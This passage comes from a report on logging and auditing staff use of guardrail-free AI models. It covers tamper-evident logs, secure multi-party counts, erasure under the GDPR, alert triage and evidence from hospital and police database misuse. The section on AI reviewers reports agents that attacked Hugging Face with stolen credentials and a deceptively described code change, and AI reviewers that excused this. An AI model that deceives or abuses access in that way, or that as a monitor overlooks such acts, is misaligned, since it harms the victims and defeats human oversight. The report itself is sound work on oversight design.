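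### Secret surveillance orders

Courts face a version of this problem. American judges issue many surveillance orders in secret so that suspects do not destroy evidence, and they often forbid the phone or internet company involved from telling anyone. The public then cannot tell how often the government uses these powers or whether it stays within them. Jonathan Frankle, Sunoo Park and colleagues addressed this in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018).

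In this system, a judge who issues an order publishes a commitment to it. The agency then publishes a commitment to its request, and the company publishes one to the data it hands over. Each adds a zero-knowledge proof that its action is consistent with the earlier steps, for example that the agency asked only for data the judge had allowed. If the court later unseals the order, anyone can check it against the commitment.

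For national totals, the courts use secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without showing each other their numbers. Suppose three judges issued 7, 3 and 12 orders. Each splits the number into two random-looking parts and sends one part to each of two higher courts:

| | Judge's number | Part for court A | Part for court B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 7 | 50 | −43 |
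| Second judge | 3 | −20 | 23 |
| Third judge | 12 | 31 | −19 |
| Sum | 22 | 61 | −39 |

Each higher court announces only its sum, and the two sums, 61 and −39, add up to the total of 22. Neither court learns any judge's number unless the two compare parts. Real systems use remainders after division, as with split keys. Frankle and colleagues arranged the calculation in levels that match the court system, so hundreds of judges do not all have to communicate with each other.

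They built prototypes and found that the proofs and the joint totals run efficiently at the scale of the federal judiciary. Most of the computation goes into making a proof, and checking one of this type takes milliseconds. Stephen Smith, the magistrate judge whose idea of a public cover sheet for each case inspired the project, estimated that federal courts issued more than 30,000 such orders in 2006. But the invented company's staff make more requests than that to guardrail-free models in a day.

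Like Certificate Transparency, the design relies on parties with different interests, so it would add little inside a single AI company and fits government use better. An agency that uses a restricted model could commit to each authorisation, the AI company could commit to the access it granted, and a proof could show a congressional office that the two match without revealing the operation. Several AI companies could also publish a joint total of the people across the industry who have guardrail-free access, without revealing their individual figures.

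### Who used the guardrail-free model in March?

To compare these techniques, suppose an auditor wants to know whether anyone outside the approved list used a model with refusals turned off during March 2027. The list has 61 people because Reyes's contract ended in January. The log gains 41,000 relevant entries a day, or 943,000 over the month's 23 working days.

1. Before March begins, the company commits to the approved list. The commitment goes into the log, and so does every later change to the list.
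2. The auditor takes the last tree head before 1 March and the first one after 31 March, both countersigned by the witnesses, and a consistency proof between them.
3. The program selects every entry between the two heads that carries the "refusals off" flag, and uses the flags in the tree to confirm that none is missing.
4. For each entry, the program checks that the responsible person was on the list at that moment.
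5. The program releases the number of entries that failed, the length of the list and the number of changes to it.

The auditor could run step 4 in several ways:

| Method | What the auditor learns | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Open the name fields | Who used the models, and when | The hash function |
| Redacted entries with a fixed code per person | When each unnamed person used the models | Whoever assigned the codes |
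| Query in an enclave | The three numbers | The chip maker, the program and the guards |
| Count with added noise | A figure such as 2 when the truth is 0 | Whoever adds the noise |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The three numbers | The equations and any secret setup |

The enclave is the sensible choice for a monthly check. The entries take up about 1.9 gigabytes, which an ordinary server can hash in under a minute. A zero-knowledge proof would be far slower, because each SHA-256 hash must be expressed as tens of thousands of equations. With several hashes per entry, a million entries would probably take a large machine hours or days, though newer hash functions designed for such proofs would be much faster. The company might accept the wait once a year, or when the auditor suspects that someone has tampered with the enclave.

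If nobody outside the list used the models, the auditor receives 0 failures, 61 people and, say, 2 changes, but no names or prompts. If Reyes's old login still works and someone uses it 14 times on 9 March, the auditor receives 14 failures. The company cannot produce a valid proof of 0, so it must either report the 14 or refuse to answer, and the rules should treat a refusal as a failed check. The custodians can then open those 14 entries and leave the other 942,986 closed.

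The last two numbers help reveal brief changes to the list that step 4 would not detect. For example, an executive could add a friend in the morning and remove the friend that evening. Two changes to the list are easy to explain, but 30 would be worth a closer look.

### Deleting content from an append-only log

The GDPR limits how long an organisation can keep personal data and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. An AI company with staff in Europe has to follow these rules for the names and prompts in its log, but removing an entry from a Merkle tree breaks every later proof.

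The company can satisfy both requirements by destroying each transcript's key and keeping its hash. The log already contains only a commitment to each transcript, with the text stored elsewhere, so the gateway just has to encrypt every transcript with its own key. To delete a transcript, the custodians destroy its key and salt. The encrypted text may survive on backups or write-once discs, but nobody can read it. The commitment stays in the tree, so the proofs still work, and without the salt nobody can use it to test a guess about the text. Separate keys are practical because two million 32-byte keys a day take up only 64 megabytes. They have to be in a store that permanently deletes data, since one forgotten backup of the keys would undo every deletion.

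Names need the same protection as transcripts. If the log contains "Ana Reyes" in plain text, destroying the key to her transcript leaves her name there forever. The permanent part of the log should contain only a commitment to her name, and the name itself should be encrypted under a key that the custodians can destroy.

Lawyers can still argue about whether the leftover hash is personal data. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, looked at the same problem for blockchains in 2018 and concluded that destroying the secret behind a commitment comes close to erasing the data, but did not declare the two equivalent. A company should get legal advice before relying on this method.

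An executive who had misused R-9 could also try to destroy the evidence by asking the company to erase the transcripts on privacy grounds. Under the GDPR, the company can refuse if it needs the data for legal claims or to meet a legal obligation. It should route such requests through the custodians and block the destruction of any key in an open case. Whenever the custodians destroy a key, a separate log entry should record the reason and who approved it. An auditor could then check how many keys they destroyed ahead of schedule, and for whom.

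### How long to keep the records

Thirty days is a reasonable window for software that looks for attacks in progress, but far too short for catching insiders. Anthropic took about seven months to find its model's January break-in, and JPMorgan's staff had been texting for six years when regulators fined the bank.

A secret loyalty that passes from model to model could take even longer to surface. Investigators would then want to know who fine-tuned the original model and with what data. The company may have retired that model by then, so the retention period for its logs has to depend on the models descended from it.

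A possible schedule follows. The periods are judgements, apart from the five years, which matches the time limit for prosecuting most US federal crimes.

| Record | How long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tree heads and entry hashes | Indefinitely | They take up 16 gigabytes a year, and every other check needs them |
| Metadata | 10 years | It shows patterns across jobs and projects |
| Content of sessions with refusals off | 5 years | Prosecutors could still use it |
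| Records of fine-tuning and edits to weights, including the data used | 5 years after the company retires the last descendant | A hidden loyalty may surface late |
| Content of ordinary sessions | 1 year | Most of it is harmless and private |

Storage stays cheap even over these periods. Sessions that involve disabled refusals, fine-tuning, model internals or weights make up about 2% of entries, so at average length their content would take roughly 2 terabytes a year. Five years of it would cost about $250 a month to store at the prices assumed earlier. Fine-tuning data can be much larger, but the company often keeps it anyway.

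The schedule keeps ordinary content for only a year because of the risk of exposure, not the cost. It should keep legislators' prompts for even less time.

Records kept for decades also outlast the cryptography that protects them. If someone learns to forge today's signatures in 2040, a forged tree head from 2026 would look just as valid as a real one. The custodians can prevent this by re-signing old heads with a newer method while the old one is still secure, and sending the new signatures to the witnesses. A forger would then also have to explain why nobody had seen the forged head before.

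## Reviewing entries and acting on them

Suppose staff at the invented AI company start a million sessions a month, a session being a series of related requests from one person or that person's agents. Nearly all of them are innocent. A review has six steps:

1. Software compares each session with the user's role, project and ticket, and clears those that these records explain.
2. It ranks the rest by how unusual they are and how much harm they could do.
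3. A human reviewer examines the top of the list.
4. The reviewer asks the user about anything the records do not settle.
5. Cases without a good answer go to someone with more authority by a fixed deadline.
6. The reviewer enters the decision and the reasons for it in the log.

### Clearing sessions that other records explain

Hospitals have a similar problem. Strict limits on access could delay treatment, so staff can usually open far more patient records than they need, and hospitals rely on checking the access log afterwards. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) proposes clearing an access automatically if the hospital's existing data gives a reason for it. For example, if Alice has an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her record.

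An explanation is a path through the hospital's database that starts with the patient and ends with the person who opened the record. Dave's path runs from Alice to her appointment to Dave. A nurse's path has an extra step, from Dave to the people who work with him. An appointment with another doctor does not explain Dave's access unless a further link connects that doctor to Dave. One general form of path, called a template, can clear thousands of accesses. Software can find common templates automatically, and an administrator then approves them.

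Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week of records from the University of Michigan Health System, covering about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users. The templates explained over 94% of accesses on the seventh day.

That figure overstates how well the method works, because most accesses were repeats, in which a user returned to a record they had opened before, and one template explained all of those. A doctor's own appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of first-time accesses. The researchers then used the log to infer who works with whom, by grouping users who open the same patients' records, and added data on medicines, laboratory tests and scans. This raised the share to 73%.

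Broader templates also produce explanations for accesses that had no good reason. To measure this, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equally large fake one that paired users and patients at random. With broad working groups and only the basic data, about 93% of the explained accesses were real. When they added the data on medicines, tests and scans, the share fell to 66%. Real snooping is probably harder to catch than random pairs, since a nurse curious about a patient on the same ward already works with that patient's doctor.

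At an AI company, tickets, project lists and on-call rotas can do the work of appointments.

| Hospital template | Equivalent for a model | Should it clear the metadata? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has an appointment with this doctor | An open ticket names the user and covers the model | Yes |
| The nurse works with that doctor | A teammate has such a ticket | Only for models with their safeguards on |
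| A doctor ordered a scan from the radiologist | Another team asked the user for a test | Yes, if the request came before the session |
| The user has opened this record before | The user has used this model before | No |

The last template is dangerous because it uses the first access to explain the second, even if the first was never explained. An AI company that adopted it would clear everyone's use of R-9 from the second session onwards.

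No published figure seems to exist for how much model use such templates would explain. Out of a million sessions, 60,000 would remain unexplained if the templates explained 94%, and 270,000 if they explained 73%.

In the hospital example, an appointment with Alice explains what Dave was looking at, because Alice's record is about Alice. But R-9 is the same model for every user, so a ticket explains why Ana Reyes opened it but not what she asked it to do. Software therefore has to read the content of explained sessions too.

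### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 10 of the million monthly sessions are abusive. A detector reads them all, catches 90% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only 9 of the 1,009 alerts (0.9%) are real, even though the detector correctly clears 99.9% of innocent sessions. People tend to overlook this because they focus on the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the offence is.

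*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through a similar case, in which a computer installation has a million audit records and two break-ins a day. With 100 false alarms a day, at most about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to react to them. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every break-in could wrongly flag no more than one record in 100,000. He adds that security people have long known that the best time to get past a burglar alarm is the daytime, when the guards are used to false alarms.

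Reviewing 1,009 alerts at half an hour each would keep three full-time reviewers busy. The company can afford that, but reviewers who see 111 innocent cases for every guilty one will probably stop looking carefully.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table shows the results when an alert must pass both checks. The figures for the second check are assumed, except in the last row.

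| Second check | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Removes 94% of false alerts, keeps 80% of true ones | 60 | 7.2 | 11% |
| Removes 99% of false alerts, keeps 90% of true ones | 10 | 8.1 | 45% |
| Removes 41.3% of false alerts, keeps all true ones | 587 | 9 | 1.5% |

The second row shows roughly what the company could expect from using tickets as the second check, if the tickets explained as much as the Michigan records did. But this check would also dismiss some real abuse by people with valid tickets.

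The last row uses a measured 41.3% cut in false positives. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in security, describes a system that achieved this by combining the findings of three agents that examine logs, emails and network addresses. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test of how well language models find insider threats in 51 days of simulated office records, reports results consistent with this. A cut of that size would help, but it would still leave the reviewers with nearly 600 false alerts a month.

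Two checks that read the same prompts often make the same mistakes. Prompts from a team that tests models' hacking skills look like attacks, so a second model will probably flag the same innocent people as the first. A ticket check goes wrong for unrelated reasons, such as a manager forgetting to update a project list.

The company should also have people review alerts from the riskiest sessions first. Suppose 20,000 of the million sessions involve disabled refusals, fine-tuning or access to model weights, and half of the abuse happens in them. The detector alone would then produce 20 false alerts and 4.5 true ones from these sessions, so about 18% of the alerts would be real.

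Reviewers can wait before acting on weaker alerts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alert is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so it proposes waiting-time policies. An AI company might hold a weak alert for 30 days and open a case only if the same person triggers another. Waiting loses no evidence if the log is intact, but it would be a mistake for anything that could do harm overnight.

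### From an alert to a decision

A simple comparison with colleagues is a good way to rank sessions. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes a hospital where someone used an emergency-room employee's login to view summary information on more than 763,000 patients between late 2009 and July 2011. Other employees in the same job normally viewed about 12,100. That login would have topped a monthly list of the heaviest users. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) reviews a subtler method, which compares each user's choice of patients with that of similar users, but notes that the method left out the time of day and the user's employer, both of which are in the specimen log entry.

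Software that ranks sessions for review should consider more than the number of requests, since one conversation with a model whose safeguards are disabled may matter more than a thousand routine requests. It can add points for disabled safeguards, emergency access and work outside the user's project. It should also send reviewers a few randomly chosen low-ranked sessions, so that users can't rely on staying below the cut-off to avoid review.

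Suppose Reyes's agents send 3,000 requests to R-9 on a Thursday afternoon, about twice their usual number, and some of the requests name a real bank. Her ticket is open, but the project plan does not mention the bank. The reviewer starts with the metadata and the plan, then asks the custodians to open the flagged transcripts. Tomas Okafor, who approved the access, may be able to settle the matter before anyone contacts Reyes.

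If the reviewer can't, he writes to her and asks which part of EV-311 needed the bank's name and where the results are. She replies that the test set includes a copy of the bank's login page and gives the location of the results. The reviewer checks both and closes the case. He asks for details he can check because honest and dishonest users would both say yes to "Was this for work?"

Questions become less useful if people get too many of them. *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record* (Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, 2015) reports that the Hospital Italiano de Buenos Aires made staff justify every access that its rules could not explain. The rules covered 85% of 20.5 million accesses in a year, so staff still had to justify about three million. Of the reasons they typed, 52% were nonsense or unclear abbreviations. Many users seem to have shifted to the option "patient under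 my care", which took two clicks. The legible answers still revealed legitimate access by nutrition and billing staff that the rules had missed, and the hospital planned to extend its rules to cover it. The AI company can likewise add the bank's login page to the project plan, so that the next session clears automatically.

If the reviewer suspects deliberate abuse, the custodians should preserve the transcripts and any related files before anyone questions the suspect, because a question would warn them. The case then needs a deadline, say two working days for use without guardrails and ten for other use, after which it moves automatically to someone who can suspend access. Suspending only the privileged access is often enough, and it lets an innocent person carry on with other work.

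The reviewer's decision gets its own log entry, which includes the evidence examined, the question and answer, the outcome, the reason and the reviewer's name. If Reyes later turns out to have attacked the bank, an investigator can tell whether she deceived the reviewer or the reviewer never checked the results. These entries can also expose a reviewer who closes 200 cases in an afternoon or always clears the same friend.

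### AI reviewers

Only software can read every session. Suppose the average session contains 40,000 tokens of new text, or about 30,000 words. A person would need two hours to read it, so a million sessions a month would require about 12,500 full-time readers. A small model could read them all for $40,000 a month, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

A quick scan is much cheaper than an investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much an investigation can cost. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the total to 10,000 novels.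 The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, though some of the credits went to experiments.

The investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis that was hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Some AI reviewers were also too forgiving. One of the agents under investigation had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent description, and the AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first had been too harsh, because the agent had approval from "the board", which was actually the message board where the agents under investigation were planning the attack.

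The reviewing model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule that out. Better instructions improved the results somewhat, and METR thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. This experience supports using AI to find suspicious sessions in an access log and requiring a person to read the relevant passages before closing a serious case. The model should give the entry number for every claim so the person can find the passage quickly.

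A model that reviews human users could mistake an attack for an authorised test because a prompt describes it as one. The people under review may also have trained the model, which creates a conflict of interest. An executive could order a version that overlooks certain accounts, or instruct the model to treat the executive's projects as routine.

The custodians should hold hashes of the reviewing model and its instructions, and receive an alert if either changes. They could also run a second model from another developer on their own machines, since it is unlikely to have been built to protect this company's chief executive. An open-weight model would let them do this without showing its developer the prompts, though it may be less capable.

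People should also read some of the sessions that the AI has cleared, and their chance of catching abuse depends heavily on how they choose those sessions. Suppose the AI clears 20 abusive sessions by one executive in a month with a million sessions overall. A random sample of 1,000 from the million has only about a 2% chance of including any of the 20. But if the executive had 40 sessions that month and a reviewer reads five of them at random, the chance of including at least one abusive session is about 98%.

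### When the user is an executive

Ordinary review works badly for executives because they have few peers to compare them with and can create a justification for their own access by ordering a subordinate to start a project. Their sessions should go through the same automatic checks as everyone else's, and a person should also review a fixed sample of them each month. The reviewer should look at when the project began and who asked for it, since a ticket opened ten minutes before the session is weak justification for the access.

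The reviewer must be someone the executive cannot dismiss, promote or pay, which in practice means someone on an outside custodian's staff. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before auditors examine controls they helped design. The same rule should keep anyone who recently worked for an executive from reviewing that executive's sessions.

Alerts should go to several people at once, for example the outside custodian, the head of internal audit and a board member who is not an employee. As with the holders of a split key, this helps only if they do not all answer to the executive. Each recipient may also assume that someone else is handling the alert, so one of them, preferably the custodian, has to be responsible for the case.

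A timetable set in advance saves the recipients from having to decide whether to confront a powerful person. The periods below are judgements.

| Time since the alert | Action |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The software alerts all three recipients, and the custodian preserves the transcripts |
| 2 working days | The custodian sends the executive written questions, unless other records have settled the case |
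| 5 working days | If the answers are missing or inadequate, the custodian suspends the executive's access to guardrail-free models |
| 10 working days | If the case is still open, the custodian reports it to a regulator named in advance |

Only someone outside the company should be able to close such a case. Since many alerts are false, the regulator should receive only those still unexplained after ten days of checking. A Californian developer could give the timetable some legal force by including it in its published safety framework.

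Executives may fairly object to review because their prompts may concern a merger, a lawsuit or a colleague's illness, and a leak could do real damage. This justifies limiting how many people read a session, but not exempting it from review. The reviewer can begin with metadata and a narrow question that a model answers inside an enclave, and an independent lawyer can check legally privileged text.

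An executive might also try to abolish the procedure. Forethought argues that leaders will find safeguards harder to remove if the company has implemented them efficiently and made a convincing case for them. The software can add some protection by sending the current recipients an alert about any change to the recipients, the deadlines or the list of reviewed accounts before the change takes effect.

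### Testing the whole system

A written procedure can look excellent and still fail. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, an American credit bureau that had risk registers and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers exploited in 2017. They recommend checking whether monitoring produces alerts that people can act on and whether response teams can contain a problem under real conditions. Three drills would check both for an access log.

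**Planted abuse.** A custodian arranges for testers to misbehave from real accounts. One might use R-9 under a ticket for a different model, and another might ask it to plan an attack on a company invented for the test. The custodian puts a commitment to each plan in the log beforehand, so a real offender cannot later pass off an abusive session as a test. The reviewers don't know which cases are planted.

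The drill fails if the software clears the session, ranks it too low for anyone to read it, or raises an alert that a reviewer closes without checking the user's answer. It also fails if reviewers handle an employee's planted session properly but dismiss an identical one from an executive's account. A few successes are weak evidence, because even if reviewers catch 20 out of 20 planted sessions, the true detection rate could be as low as 86% at the usual 95% confidence level.

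In an attempted-deletion test, an authorised tester with an administrator's powers tries to delete a planted entry, change the name in another, cut off the last ten minutes of the log and stop logging for one account. The American certification rule for health-record software, *§170.315(d)(10) Auditing actions on health information*, similarly requires that the software be unable to change or delete its audit entries and that it detect whether anyone has altered the log. An AI company should test its staff and outside witnesses as well as the software.

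The tester may well manage to delete the company's own copy of the entry, which is not a failure by itself. The system fails the test if the witnesses accept the next tree head, if the only alert goes to the administrator who made the change, or if the custodians cannot restore the entry. For the account with logging stopped, the tester sends a few requests and checks whether comparing the gateway's count with the log reveals them.

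On a Monday morning, the custodian picks a person and a past month. The reviewers then have two working days to reconstruct which models that person used, with which safeguards, for what purpose and with whose approval. For someone like Reyes, whose agents might send 1,400 requests a day, a month of 23 working days produces about 32,000 entries. The reviewers also have to open a small sample of transcripts and match their hashes.

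Failure might mean an agent's session that cannot be traced to a person, a transcript whose key is missing, or a week without entries when the person was at work. Taking three weeks is also a failure, even if the final account is perfect, because an investigator may need the answer before the person's next session. At least once a year, the person should be an executive, and the executive's staff should not help compile the account.

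The custodian should report every failed drill to the board within a week, with the name of the person responsible for the repair and a date for repeating the drill.

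## Whether logging deters insiders, from hospital and police records

Hospital staff and police officers have often looked up private data for personal reasons on systems that recorded each search under their names, so logging alone evidently did not stop them. The only controlled experiment on the question seems to be a 2018 hospital trial, in which nearly all offenders stopped after learning by email that somebody had noticed.

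Arguments for audit trails often mix up the effects of being logged, knowing about the log, and being told that someone has seen a particular search. Logging doesn't change people's behaviour if they don't know about it, though it helps investigators later. Knowing about the log deters people only if they expect someone to read it. Confronting them about a particular search leaves them little doubt that someone does. The hospital trial measured the effect of confrontation. Most of the other evidence consists of counts of people who got caught, which are a poor guide to deterrence of any kind.

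### Warning emails in a hospital

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large academic medical centre between January and July 2018. Monitoring software flagged 444 members of the medical staff who had opened the record of a patient they were not treating, without permission to see it. That same night, the centre emailed 219 of them to say that they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, and later confirmed that every flagged access was a breach.

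| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |
| Repeats involving the same patient | 4 | 313 |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the trial has several weaknesses. The paper's title calls the trial nonrandomised, although its text describes the warned employees as randomly selected. A copy of the trial's registration, MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, also calls the trial randomised. The paper does not compare the two groups' jobs, and its methods section includes a sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs that must belong to another study. Protenus, which sells this kind of monitoring, sponsored the trial. Nick Culbertson, one of the paper's three authors, was Protenus' chief executive, and the company promotes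 the result in its *JAMA Open Network Article*.

The trial also covers only people who had already offended once, so it cannot show whether warnings prevent first offences. A warned employee who asked a colleague to open the record would have counted as a success. Since 96% of the repeats in the unwarned group involved the same patient as the first offence, warned employees may mostly have learned not to reopen that patient's record.

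No later trial seems to have repeated the experiment, and nobody seems to have compared hospitals that review their logs with hospitals that don't. The unwarned group is the closest substitute for that comparison. The hospital logged and flagged these employees' access but did nothing about it for months, and 40% of them accessed records improperly again. This doesn't show that logging deterred the other 60%, because many of them may have already found out what they wanted.

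*Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* surveyed staff at one medical centre in Taiwan. The more closely they thought the hospital monitored their computers, the less the certainty of punishment affected their intention to follow the rules. Perhaps people who feel watched behave well anyway, or perhaps they resent the monitoring. The survey is weak evidence about behaviour because it measured intentions and used a convenience sample.

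American hospitals have had to log access to electronic patient records for about two decades, but the US health regulator, quoted by The Hospitalist, still calls staff snooping "a recurring issue".

An AI company could easily send a similar email. If Ana Reyes opened R-9 without a valid ticket, the company could notify her the same evening that the session had no recorded purpose. Speed matters, because 27% of the repeats in the unwarned group came within ten days of the first offence. But a quick message could also prompt a serious offender to destroy evidence, so the system should preserve the transcripts before it sends anything, and reviewers should handle suspected deliberate abuse themselves. False alarms are also a problem, because more than 99% of the alerts from the detector described earlier would concern innocent people, whereas every email in the trial went to a real offender.

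### Police officers who searched anyway

Flock Safety's number-plate camera system logs every search, yet some officers have left evidence of their own misuse in the log. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool for stalking* (2026) describes the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, who looked up the plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. State agents arrested him in November 2025, and he died before trial. The Institute for Justice lists an officer in Lufkin, Texas, who allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew.

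At least one of these officers knew the risk. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* quotes an affidavit about an officer in Orange City, Florida, who ran his ex-girlfriend's plate at least 69 times. A colleague saw the plate on his screen and told him to stop because he could get into trouble. He replied that he knew and was going to stop.

Most officers who made improper searches probably didn't expect anyone to read the log. An officer in Niceville, Florida, who lost his job over 192 such searches, told the Post that "pretty much everybody" in the department misused the system and that the department didn't audit it enough. His chief replied that an audit had found only one offender.

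The reasons officers typed would have made the searches hard to review anyway. An advocacy group in Joplin, Missouri, obtained the local police force's log and found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason, such as "suspicious" or "drugs", and that fewer than 3% were linked to a criminal case. According to a criminal complaint, an officer in Wisconsin labelled searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in public office.

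### Who noticed

The Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers by August 2026, 46 of them on Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers were spying on current or former partners, those partners' new partners, or women they wanted to meet. By late September, the Post's count had doubled to at least 100 police employees, according to Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026). Neither count includes how each case came to light, but individual cases were discovered in different ways.

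| Case | Alleged misuse | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Police chief, Braselton, Georgia | About 600 searches | The victim, after he told her he had used the cameras |
| Officer, Milwaukee | Nearly 180 searches in two months | The victims, on a public website |
| Deputy, Pinellas County, Florida | 300 searches for a woman he wanted to date | Reporters who studied the audit data |
| Deputy, Whiteside County, Illinois | Hundreds of searches for the same plates | Reporters who contacted the sheriff |
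| Investigator, Chesterfield County, Virginia | Not specified | Colleagues |
| Dispatch supervisor, Conyers, Georgia | More than 30 searches | An audit |
| Six police employees, Savannah, Georgia | Not specified | Flock's audit software |

The Milwaukee case comes from Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. The victims looked up their own plates on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects the search logs that police forces release. The website's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* complains that Flock has since removed names and plates from one type of log, which makes it harder for victims to discover that someone is tracking them. A frontier model has no equivalent of a license plate, so someone whose bank an insider plans to attack with R-9 can't look up the bank's name in the log, even if the log is public.

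Agencies found more cases themselves once software scanned the logs. In April 2026 Flock introduced an optional tool that flags suspicious search patterns, such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by off-duty officers. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) reports that audits with the tool led to internal investigations and, in some cases, criminal charges in Georgia. Savannah dismissed six employees, and DeKalb County suspended eight after its own audit. By November WSB-TV had reported on at least 40 officers in the state (*2 former officers arrested, accused of misusing Flock cameras*, 2026). Some of their searches dated from 2024, so up to two years passed before anyone acted on the log entries.

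Only about a quarter of agencies had switched the tool on by August. Flock's chief executive announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) that the company will make it compulsory. Fortune (2026) reports that the deadline is 1 January and that the system will lock out anyone whose searches it flags until the agency has reviewed them. A lockout is a blunter confrontation than an email. If Flock published the rate of suspicious searches before and after that date, the figures would be the best evidence on deterrence since the hospital trial.

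### How much misuse stays hidden

Flock and its investors treat the arrests as proof that the safeguards work. The ACLU responds that nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95% of the officers who misuse the system or 5%, because the total number is unknown. The 100 known cases would imply about 105 offenders at the higher rate and 2,000 at the lower.

The number of people caught equals the number of offenders multiplied by the share who get caught, and both can change at once. A police force that deters all misuse will report no cases, but so will one that never looks for it. A rise in cases, as in Georgia, means either that officers are misusing the system more or that their employers are looking harder, and the timing suggests that employers are looking harder.

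Older counts have the same defect of covering only cases that employers recorded, no matter who first noticed them. In 2016 the Associated Press published a count of officers and other employees who had misused police databases between 2013 and 2015. In more than 325 cases, they were fired, were suspended or resigned. The reporters examined records from all 50 states and about three dozen large cities and, according to the digital rights group EFF, found another 250 cases that ended in a reprimand, counselling or similar action. An extract quoted by the Cato Institute adds more than 90 cases in which the discipline was unspecified and warns that the true number was surely far higher. No agency keeps a national total.

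Police agencies in California confirmed 117 cases of misuse of a state database in 2016, 50% more than in 2011, according to EFF. The total rose to 143 in 2017, but EFF's *The California Attorney General’s Office Says It’s Finally Taking Database Abuse Seriously* describes that as the first comprehensive count, so better reporting may explain some or all of that rise.

Minnesota best illustrates the gap between known and possible misuse, because its state auditor examined the searches themselves. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases* (2013) reports that over 11,000 law enforcement staff looked up more than 1.4 million people in the driver's licence database in one fiscal year. State investigations had confirmed misuse by 88 of these staff, or 0.8%, but more than half of all users had made questionable searches. The Austin Daily Herald's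 *Minn. audit finds half of cops did questionable searches* (2016) describes these as searches for themselves, for people with their own surname, or disproportionately for one sex.

The headline overstates what the auditor proved. An officer named Johnson will come across many unrelated Johnsons in Minnesota, and some officers may look themselves up to test the system. According to the minutes of a hearing at the Minnesota Legislature (2013), the auditors had not determined whether these searches were misuse, so the true rate of misuse could be anywhere from 0.8% to more than half. The logs already existed, but neither of the two agencies responsible did much monitoring or had a written policy on punishment, as the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor noted in a later update. Of the 88 known offenders, 44 received a letter, 28 had their access suspended and two lost their jobs, according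 to CBS News.

An organisation can estimate how many offenders go undetected by comparing the results of two independent searches. Suppose audit software finds 40 offenders, reporters find 25, and ten people are on both lists. The software caught ten of the reporters' 25, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of all offenders, there are about 100 in total. The estimate is too low if both methods find the same conspicuous people, such as those who search for one licence plate hundreds of times, and miss the careful ones.

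The other way is to draw entries at random and investigate each one fully. US government auditors did this in 2024 with 498 FBI searches and found that four broke the rules, which puts the true rate between about 0.2% and 2% at the 95% confidence level. This estimate covers only violations that a reviewer can recognise, so it would miss searches justified by a well-prepared false reason.

### FBI searches for Americans

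The FBI's searches of foreign surveillance data are a rare case with published error rates under several sets of rules. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including messages to and from Americans. FBI staff may search this data for an American's name only if they have specific facts suggesting they will find foreign intelligence.

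The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) reports that Justice Department reviewers began to see a rise in improper searches around 2016, many by staff who misunderstood the rule. From 2019 the FBI required staff to give a reason for each search about an American, but let them choose it from a list. The violations continued, including a batch of searches for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2021 the court that supervises the programme doubted whether choosing from a list amounted to stating facts, and that autumn the FBI made staff type the facts themselves.

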